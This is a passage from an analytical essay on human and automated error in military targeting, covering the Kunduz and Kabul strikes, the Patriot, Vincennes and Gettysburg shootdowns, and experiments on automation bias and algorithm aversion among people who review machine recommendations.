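*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Unlike automation bias, it can occur without a machine suggesting the belief. In Kabul the belief came from a real lead. McKenzie still maintained afterwards that the first compound was an ISIS-K site, and said the group had launched rockets from there within a day of the strike. The cell mistakenly decided that this Corolla was the one in the reports, and then interpreted everything its driver did on that assumption.

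An example with invented numbers shows why more watching did not help. Suppose that one in ten white Corollas stopping at the compound belonged to attackers. The cell then sees four things, such as men loading jugs, each of which is 80 per cent likely if the driver is an attacker and 60 per cent likely if he is an aid worker. If these clues are independent, they raise the probability that he is an attacker from 10 per cent to about 26 per cent. But if the cell assumes that each is five times as likely for an attacker, the same four clues raise it to more than 98 per cent. The video is the same in both cases, but in the second the cell has not asked how often innocent people do these things too.

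Kunduz fits the same pattern of confirmation bias. The gunship's crew had already settled on the hospital when the coordinates led them to a different building, and they trusted the description over the coordinates. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof 2026) attributes both strikes to confirmation bias. CENTCOM's published summary of the Kunduz strike doesn't use the term, but it lists poor communication, coordination and situational awareness.

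### The five questions

According to the official accounts, no machine recommended a target in either strike. The third question therefore becomes whether anyone used evidence other than what the first match was based on.

| Question | Kunduz | Kabul |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the particular object? | The crew could see the building but not what it was for | Eight hours of video, but nothing that established who the driver was |
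| Time to weigh it? | Enough to query the target with the ground force | Eight hours, but no study of the driver's normal routine |
| Independent evidence? | Yes, in the coordinates and the no-strike list, but the crew discounted the first and nobody checked the second | Separate reports of a white Corolla, none known to identify this one |
| Power to refuse? | Yes | Yes |
| Did a refusal change the outcome? | Nobody refused beforehand; the ground commander stopped the attack after half an hour | No refusal on the public record |

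McKenzie stressed that Kabul "was not a rushed strike", but also said that the threat had left no time to establish a pattern of life, a picture of someone's routine built up over a longer period. Both statements can be true. The cell had hours to watch the car but apparently did not use them to find out who occupied the compound where it stopped longest. Finding out might have taken less time than watching the car did, and it could have contradicted the theory, which more video of the same car was unlikely to do.

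The separate intelligence in Kabul was also weaker than it looked. As McKenzie described it, the report that a cell leader was dropping off supplies did not place the leader in this car, and the strike cell made that connection itself. The report may have seemed to corroborate the video because it came from a different source.

The crewed gunship and the remotely piloted drone both easily satisfy Directive 3000.09, because they let people exercise as much judgment as they want over the use of force.

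### Comparing machines with the human record

Both strikes support the case for letting software finish the targeting, which is that software should be compared with what tired and frightened people really do, not with an ideal commander who verifies everything. Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

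This principle is hard to fault, because if a weapon chose wrongly less often than people in the same conditions, rejecting it for being imperfect would cost lives. But applying the principle requires an error rate for people, which can't be calculated from two disasters. The military investigates when civilians die, but rarely when a crew looks twice at a building and holds its fire, so the cases in which human judgment worked are mostly missing from the record. The study's figure has the same limitation, since it is a share of the incidents that went wrong and does not show how many identifications people got right.

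The two strikes also give mixed evidence about what software would have done. At Kunduz, a gun that fired at the coordinates it was given would have hit an empty field at first and the Taliban building later. The hospital became the target because the crew were willing to look around for something that fitted the description. Yet a program that searched for a large building near a field could have picked the hospital too. In Kabul, a program set to find a white Corolla that visited the compound would have flagged Ahmadi's car at 8:52. It might also have detected the child, if its designers had trained it to look for children.

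Software with a lower error rate than human crews could still hit more wrong targets in total. Suppose crews choose wrongly in 2 strikes out of 100 and software in 1 out of 100, but the software lets commanders carry out 1,000 strikes in the time that 100 used to take. The number of wrong targets rises from 2 to 10. Crootof argues more generally that AI can increase both the number of targets an operator engages and the effect of human errors. She blames the Pentagon's way of choosing targets for the strikes in Kunduz and Kabul and the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and does not conclude that AI is the main problem.

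Opponents of autonomous weapons reply that a person on the spot can notice that something does not fit, and stop. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) draws on his own mistake to argue for keeping people in the decision. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he writes. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

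Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. He objects to their use in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that soldiers work out which by inferring intent from context, while a computer only compares pixels with learned patterns. Although the weapons at Kunduz and Kabul were in the air, each choice concerned buildings and people in a crowded city, so his argument should apply there too.

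But the Kabul cell did infer intent from context, which led it to mistake a day of errands for a bomb plot. Ramos's own story is not a case of a person noticing a mismatch either. He acknowledges this and says the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. His experience is therefore better evidence for using software to challenge human decisions than for relying on people to catch errors unaided.

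Kunduz is better evidence for the reply, because a person did eventually stop that attack. MSF staff could call American officials, and the officials could reach a commander with the authority to halt the gunship. Nobody could have called off a munition flying without a radio link. Stopping the gunship still took nineteen minutes from the first warning, and CENTCOM judged that several people had responded inadequately. In Kabul the cell fired a single missile, so anyone who doubted the target had to speak up before launch.

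The remedies after the two strikes addressed different weaknesses. After Kunduz, the military loaded the no-strike database onto aircraft so that crews would depend less on the radio. This would probably have saved the hospital, but it would not have protected Ahmadi, because registers of protected sites don't list private cars. After Kabul, Said suggested that strike cells include a "red team" to question the others' conclusions. A red team member could have asked who worked at the compound where the car kept stopping, if the rest of the cell had been willing to wait for the answer.

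## Air defence crews and automated identification: Patriot, Vincennes and Gettysburg

People chose the targets in Kunduz and Kabul without a machine's suggestion. Air defence crews have worked with such suggestions for decades, because they may have only a minute or two to decide whether an object on a radar screen is a missile, an enemy aircraft or one of their own. The Army's Patriot missile system in 2003 and the Navy cruisers Vincennes in 1988 and Gettysburg in 2024 shot down aircraft that posed no threat, though each time someone on the firing side had the authority to hold fire.

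### How Patriot classifies a target

Patriot is a US Army system that uses a radar, a control station and launchers to shoot down aircraft and missiles. The radar detects an object, and a computer classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics, including its response to *identification friend or foe* (IFF). In IFF, a ground station sends a coded signal and a transponder on the aircraft answers. A correct answer marks the aircraft as friendly. The lack of an answer is only weak evidence that the object is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken.

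Crews can run Patriot in semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s that was designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A mistaken shot would have mattered little in a nuclear war, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and identification is harder.

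John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems. He says that when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, but the developers he spoke to took no notice.

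### The Tornado and the anti-radiation missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The missile struck at about 18,000 feet, just after the pilot had begun to descend, and killed him and his navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry.

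The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. Their computer also held criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the battery itself. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. A symbol on the crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide. They got no reply to an IFF challenge and fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

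The criteria were a coarse human direction, set long before that night. They described a class of objects that a battery could treat as attackers, and the computer determined which object in the sky belonged to that class. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also criticised the rules of engagement as not robust enough to stop a crew firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The crew were the last people who could have caught the error, but they had been trained mainly on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms.

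The lack of an IFF reply was one of the characteristics the computer had used to classify the object, so the IFF challenge was not an independent check. The Board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. This fault therefore helped produce the wrong label and then seemed to confirm it.

Better evidence existed, but the crew had no access to it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could contact battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The crew also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, although a Mode 1 challenge would also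 have failed if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The crew could have refused to fire, and this would probably have changed the outcome. The Board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew could not have known this, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

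### Trusting a system that is usually right

That trust had some basis. The Defense Science Board's (2005) review of Patriot's performance in Iraq called its missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

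At that ratio, even very accurate software produces many false alarms relative to correct warnings. If it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights, alongside nine correct warnings. Almost a third of its missile warnings would be wrong, but a crew who knew only that it classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly would have little reason to hesitate.

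These numbers are invented, but the real record was not much better. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements in the war were against friendly aircraft. The other nine were against ballistic missiles, so the only "anti-radiation missile" a battery engaged was the Tornado. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, believing it was an enemy one, but nobody was hurt.

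The Defense Science Board also found that the encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the reviewers were puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

### The order that fired a missile

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before any launch and improvised a form of human approval. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

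About ten days after the first shootdown, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes how pulses from Patriot radars could create the false track of a ballistic missile when the radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft.

The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who was responsible for several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot it under pressure.

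The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker as it nears the target. When the seeker found no ballistic missile, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Software had finished the targeting twice, first when the computer created a target out of interference and again when the seeker picked the only real object it could find. Nobody had selected the F/A-18, and Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged it.

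The operating mode changed what the order meant. In semi-automatic mode, firing would have required a separate decision after the launchers were brought to ready. The director might still have approved the shot, since the display showed a ballistic missile and there was little time, but would have known that this was the decision to fire.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the interceptor after launch, which Patriot's operators can do. The board found that there had been enough evidence to justify stopping it. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unjustified and calls the finding an example of hindsight bias. His view is more convincing as an account of what people can do in such a situation, because the director had only moments to realise that a missile had launched unintentionally and that the threat on the screen was false.

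### What Hawley blamed, and what the Army changed

The general in charge of the Army's air defence school described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how to make operators vigilant at the right time. Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of work, which specialists call *supervisory control*. An operator who mostly watches a machine gets little practice at its task, but must understand an unusual situation quickly enough to take over.

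The Army made this worse after 1991 by reducing its crews' experience and training. Crews qualified by carrying out set drills correctly, and the Army's inquiry criticised this emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if someone is at the controls.

His history of the rules is also relevant to Directive 3000.09. He writes that air defence systems had operated for roughly twenty years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. He links it to an earlier law on strategic missile defences, which barred systems that could fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority." In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how developers designed air defences or how crews used them, because the Army could claim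 to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

Hawley's paper is a personal account, and his warnings went unheeded, so he has an interest in presenting the shootdowns as predictable. But the British Board and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. Ding describes an Army research project that began as a study of operators' alertness and ended with a warning against blaming them too much. He places more responsibility on how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software, with most user feedback arriving too late to change the design.

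The most drastic change came immediately after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the specific engagement. Hawley says that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to get approval. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule did no harm that time. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

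The Army also accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added oversight to firing decisions, trained crews on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training by much, and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. Hawley reports that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

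The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. The IFF measures could have prevented the Tornado shootdown without requiring the Patriot crew to make a better decision in one minute.

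Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. He considers too little trust in the system a danger, as well as too much. He advises that crews learn from experience when they can rely on the system and when they need to look more closely.

### An airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and controls the ship's missiles. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear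 Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily from take-off and was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit it. It transmitted only a civilian IFF code. Yet the captain, William Rogers, heard reports that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards his ship and gaining speed.

The misidentification began when an operator selected the aircraft as it left the airport. His IFF reader did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it stayed pointed at Bandar Abbas, where it picked up a code associated with Iranian F-14s, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. He reported an F-14, and the identification persisted. When an officer stood up and suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

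Rogers had said he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held off. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a console operator began reporting that it was losing altitude. The senior air-warfare officer passed this on without checking his own console, where the correct altitude was available. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the operators. Rogers was watching large displays that could not show altitude in real time, and much of his attention was on the gunboats. He fired at about 10 miles, three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

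Investigators have never fully explained the reports that the aircraft was descending. Medical experts advising Fogarty suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit the situation they expect. Fogarty also considered it possible that the operator had confused altitude with range, which was decreasing. Ding reports that later researchers put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. In the 1970s an engineer on the Aegis project argued for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times.

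Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a Navy history of the incident, offers another explanation. Vincennes had first labelled the airliner as track 4474. The computer then switched the airliner to 4131, the number another ship had assigned it, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards a carrier far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

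Fogarty's report rules out one kind of track confusion, in which two aircraft share a number. But its timeline records that an operator called up track number 4474 less than three minutes before the missiles hit and found an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. This fits Cox's account, although it does not explain why several operators remembered seeing a low altitude for the airliner itself. They may have been remembering altitudes they saw after the missiles struck, when the falling aircraft passed through 7,800 feet.

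The crew acted against correct data that they had misread, failed to consult or requested under the wrong track number, so it is only partly accurate to say that they overrode a machine that was right. Aegis had the correct altitude and civilian code, but it could not identify the type of aircraft, and its track numbering may have misled the crew. There is no clear evidence that anyone saw the reading that the airliner was climbing and deliberately rejected it. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the system's data.

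Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistaken report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield, was not answering warnings and could have attacked from its actual altitude. If Crowe was right, correcting the error would probably not have saved the airliner.

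The captain of the frigate USS Sides, using a less advanced radar, independently and correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. According to Cox, he did not tell Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than his own.

The tapes also changed the public account. When Fogarty's findings emerged, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Crowe had initially announced that Aegis tracked the aircraft descending at 7,500 feet. Without a recording of what the system had shown, investigators would have found it much harder to separate the crew's errors from the machine's.

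### A cruiser with a degraded picture

On 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea as it returned to the carrier Harry S. Truman. Both of the jet's crew members ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser narrowly missed another F/A-18F. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had just attacked the carrier's strike group with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for one of the cruise missiles.

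In December 2025 the U.S. Navy released its command investigation, a 152-page report according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes its main findings. The ship's IFF and Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had both been failing intermittently. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

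The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF had failed. Not knowing was more dangerous than the failure itself, because anyone who knew about it would have understood that a missing reply was not evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The crew also missed or ignored calls to cease fire. Gettysburg had rejoined the strike group only three days earlier, after operating with it for seven of the previous 45 days, and had taken no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis.

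Despite the degraded picture, the investigators found the captain's decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that his team could not help him regain an understanding of the situation, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shooting. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy cited a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge errors firmly enough.

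The Navy replaced the captain about a month later, and by the time it released the report it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Officials said the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, so replacing one captain could not solve it. Software repairs alone would not make a crew question what they saw.

### What human approval can prevent

These shootdowns involve three kinds of failure: deferring to a machine that is wrong, overriding one that is right, and deciding based on a false picture of the situation. The third can happen even when the decision is sensible given what the person knows. The 2003 F/A-18 case involved more than one of these failures.

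| Aircraft | Main failure | Role of human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew deferred to a wrong classification | The crew decided to fire |
| F/A-18, 2003 | The director acted on a false track and did not realise that the order would cause a launch | A separate approval could have prevented the unintended launch |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The crew misreported an aircraft that the system was tracking correctly | The captain decided to fire |
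| F/A-18F, 2024 | The captain judged unsoundly on a degraded picture | The captain decided to fire |

Requiring human approval can prevent the first kind of failure only if the person has a reason to doubt the machine and a way to check it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had neither. A direct link to controllers who knew which aircraft were returning would have given them a real choice. If there is no time to use such a link, the safeguards have to come earlier, in the classification criteria and the routes that friendly aircraft fly.

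Requiring human approval cannot prevent people from overriding correct data, because the final decision is still theirs. A system that warns the crew when their reports conflict with its data would be more useful. On Vincennes, a prominent warning that the aircraft was climbing might have led someone to question the reports that it was descending, and Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing this information on the large displays. Automatically blocking fire at any climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have been a stronger safeguard, but an attacker could exploit it by imitating an airliner.

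A false picture is harder to deal with, since adding another person to approve the shot achieves little if that person sees the same screen, unless someone knows that the picture is unreliable. Gettysburg's crew could have used their authority better if the display had shown that the IFF was down, or if the sailors who knew about its faults had told those on watch. Even a careful and independent-minded officer may approve the wrong shot if nobody has any sign that the data are false.

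The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is the clearest case for requiring approval, because the director did not intend to fire. A separate firing decision would have prevented that misunderstanding, but the screen would still have shown a false ballistic missile approaching, and the director might have decided to fire at it.

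## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

The air defence shootdowns show that trained people can approve a machine's mistake. But each had several causes, so they can't show how often reviewers miss such mistakes or which change would help most. Experiments can answer these questions better, because researchers know when the machine is wrong and can change one condition at a time. Their results are mixed. Volunteers in some experiments abandoned correct answers after receiving random advice, while Israeli military personnel in another were less willing to approve a strike if the information came from an AI system.

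### Errors with an imperfect aid

Much of this research began in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The 80 participants were student volunteers, and half had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The students who had only the flight instruments outperformed those who also had the computer.

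The researchers distinguished two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the aid gives no alert, as when a program fails to flag a clinic next to the target and the officer doesn't look for one. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a program mislabels a bus garage as a missile workshop and the officer approves the strike. Most later experiments on weapons have tested only errors of commission, which are easier to set up.

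Mary Cummings, an engineer, studied similar problems in the control of the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. In a test of a simple aid for retargeting the missile, higher levels of automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance, and the results pointed to a risk of automation bias. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues later tested whether missile strike planners rely more on automation when they are short of time. Under time pressure, the planners used the software significantly more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. This only partly supports the hypothesis, since a planner can ask the software for more help and still check its answers.

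### How often people follow bad advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random, although participants did not know this. They answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

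When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. The 423 people in the second, which ran online, did so 67.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent for initial answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their identification in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that showed its answer in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid robot that talked and gestured.

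This deference could be sensible reasoning from a false belief rather than blind obedience. Suppose a participant is right 65 per cent of the time and assumes the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the participant should expect the robot to be right in about 68 per cent of their disagreements, and so should switch. The robot was actually guessing, so it was right in only about 35 per cent of them. Participants in the second experiment did rate the robot as more capable at the task than themselves, and those who rated its intelligence higher deferred to it more. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they never learned whether any answer was correct, so they had little chance to discover how inaccurate it was.

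The task also relied on memory and gave participants almost nothing to check. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend it to model real targeting procedures. The results are better evidence about a reviewer who has only a fading memory of the target than about an analyst with an hour of video.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, using a task in which they could check the advice they received. Horowitz oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on features such as the shape of its tail. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

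Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. This figure isn't comparable with Holbrook's, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. It also counts changes for better and for worse, so it measures openness to advice more than bias. A human analyst with extensive testing and training persuaded people most often. When the adviser was still in training, people followed the AI more readily than the human.

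Future officers have since taken part in the same experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent.

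Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. They estimated that the cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time, less than half the civilians' rate of 18.2 per cent.

### Rejecting good advice

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it is better than the alternative. In war, this could mean missing a launcher that is about to fire, or bombing a building after software correctly warned that it is a clinic.

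The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found this tendency in targeting decisions. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information about the strike eliminated the gap, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

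This study is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. It uses more realistic materials and a more relevant sample than the robot experiments. But it compares trust in two sources, and people who trust a machine less than an officer can still trust both too much. A lower approval rate also doesn't show better judgment. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. An officer who refuses 20 may have caught all 10 errors, or may have refused 20 valid targets and approved all 10 errors. To distinguish these cases, an experiment must include proposals known to be wrong and count how many the officers refuse.

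The effect of the explanations is similarly hard to interpret. A commenter on Schneier's post who had read the paper describes them as three pieces of source data shown with each proposed strike. The officers' greater willingness to approve strikes was an improvement if the data let them see that a target was sound, but if a program selects the data that support its own recommendation, the same display could make a wrong target more convincing. The display would not be an independent check in either case.

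Kahn and colleagues also report high rates of algorithm aversion, at 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. These figures are probably much too high. The researchers define aversion as rejecting correct advice, and say they tested for bias using trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice, and the AI should have contradicted the cadet in only about half of those. The researchers count 516 trials, so they seem to have included those in which the AI agreed. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

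A third military study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees watched 20-second clips in which a person approached their colleagues and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels had no significant effect among 54 trainees who watched clear footage. The researchers then blurred the footage to make the labels more useful and tested another 27 trainees, with the same result.

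The trainees ignored the labels even though their own judgment was unreliable. In one set of clear clips, replacing a rifle with an oddly shaped camera cut the estimated chance of a correct decision from 94 to 32 per cent, so they would usually have shot the person holding the camera. They remained confident even when they were wrong.

The study was too small to show that labels have no effect. For one kind of blurred clip, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with none. Even this 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller but still serious effect. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed. Since the researchers had made wrong labels common, the trainees may have lost trust sooner than they would have with a good commercial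 system.

### What makes people defer more or less

These studies don't support a single rate at which people defer to machines. Several of them do show which conditions change it.

| Condition | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Horowitz and Kahn | About 3.5 percentage points more switching after AI advice |
| Description of the AI as extensively tested | Horowitz and Kahn | About 1.7 points more switching than for an AI still in testing |
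| Description of the adviser, AI or human, as extensively tested | Kahn and colleagues | Cadets switched nearly twice as often |
| Skill at the task | Horowitz and Kahn | About 1.1 points less switching after AI advice for each of five practice rounds a person got right |
| Background in AI | Horowitz and Kahn | 20 per cent switched at the lowest level, 25 per cent at the peak and 16 per cent at the highest level |
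| Confidence in the first answer | Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | People who gave way had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, and those who held out at 66 |

Most of these effects are small, and some of the deference is reasonable. People who are unsure or unskilled should take more advice, and everyone should give more weight to an adviser that has passed proper tests. The cadets responded to the description of testing but hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers. This is how a good reviewer should behave if the description is true. If a contractor or commander overstates a system's test results, the same reviewer will trust it too much.

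The harder rounds gave people less time and also hid more of the aircraft, so they don't isolate the effect of time pressure. People with a little experience of AI deferred more than people with none, so more experience doesn't always mean less deference. In a study that used real and synthetic faces, people with a positive view of AI seemed more likely to be misled by its guidance, according to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*.

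Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The Australian trainees fit this pattern, as they quickly became sceptical when they saw mistakes. In targeting, however, a mistake may never be discovered. The program then keeps its good record, and the next reviewer has more reason to trust it.

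Having people record their own judgment before they see the machine's is a common proposal, but it doesn't prevent deference. Both robot experiments and both aircraft experiments did this, and many participants still switched. Deciding first might reduce deference, but finding out would require a comparison group that saw the advice first, and these experiments had none. It does leave a record of what the person thought without the machine, which would help investigators after a bad strike.

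### Remedies that researchers have tested

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, but not errors of omission, in which they miss something the machine did not flag. Such training might help targeting officers reject a wrong entry on a list, but it would do little to help them notice an unlisted clinic next to a target.

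In the same study, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the automation had not flagged, and as likely to follow its directions when other information contradicted them. A rule that only requires more people to sign off may therefore not reduce these errors.

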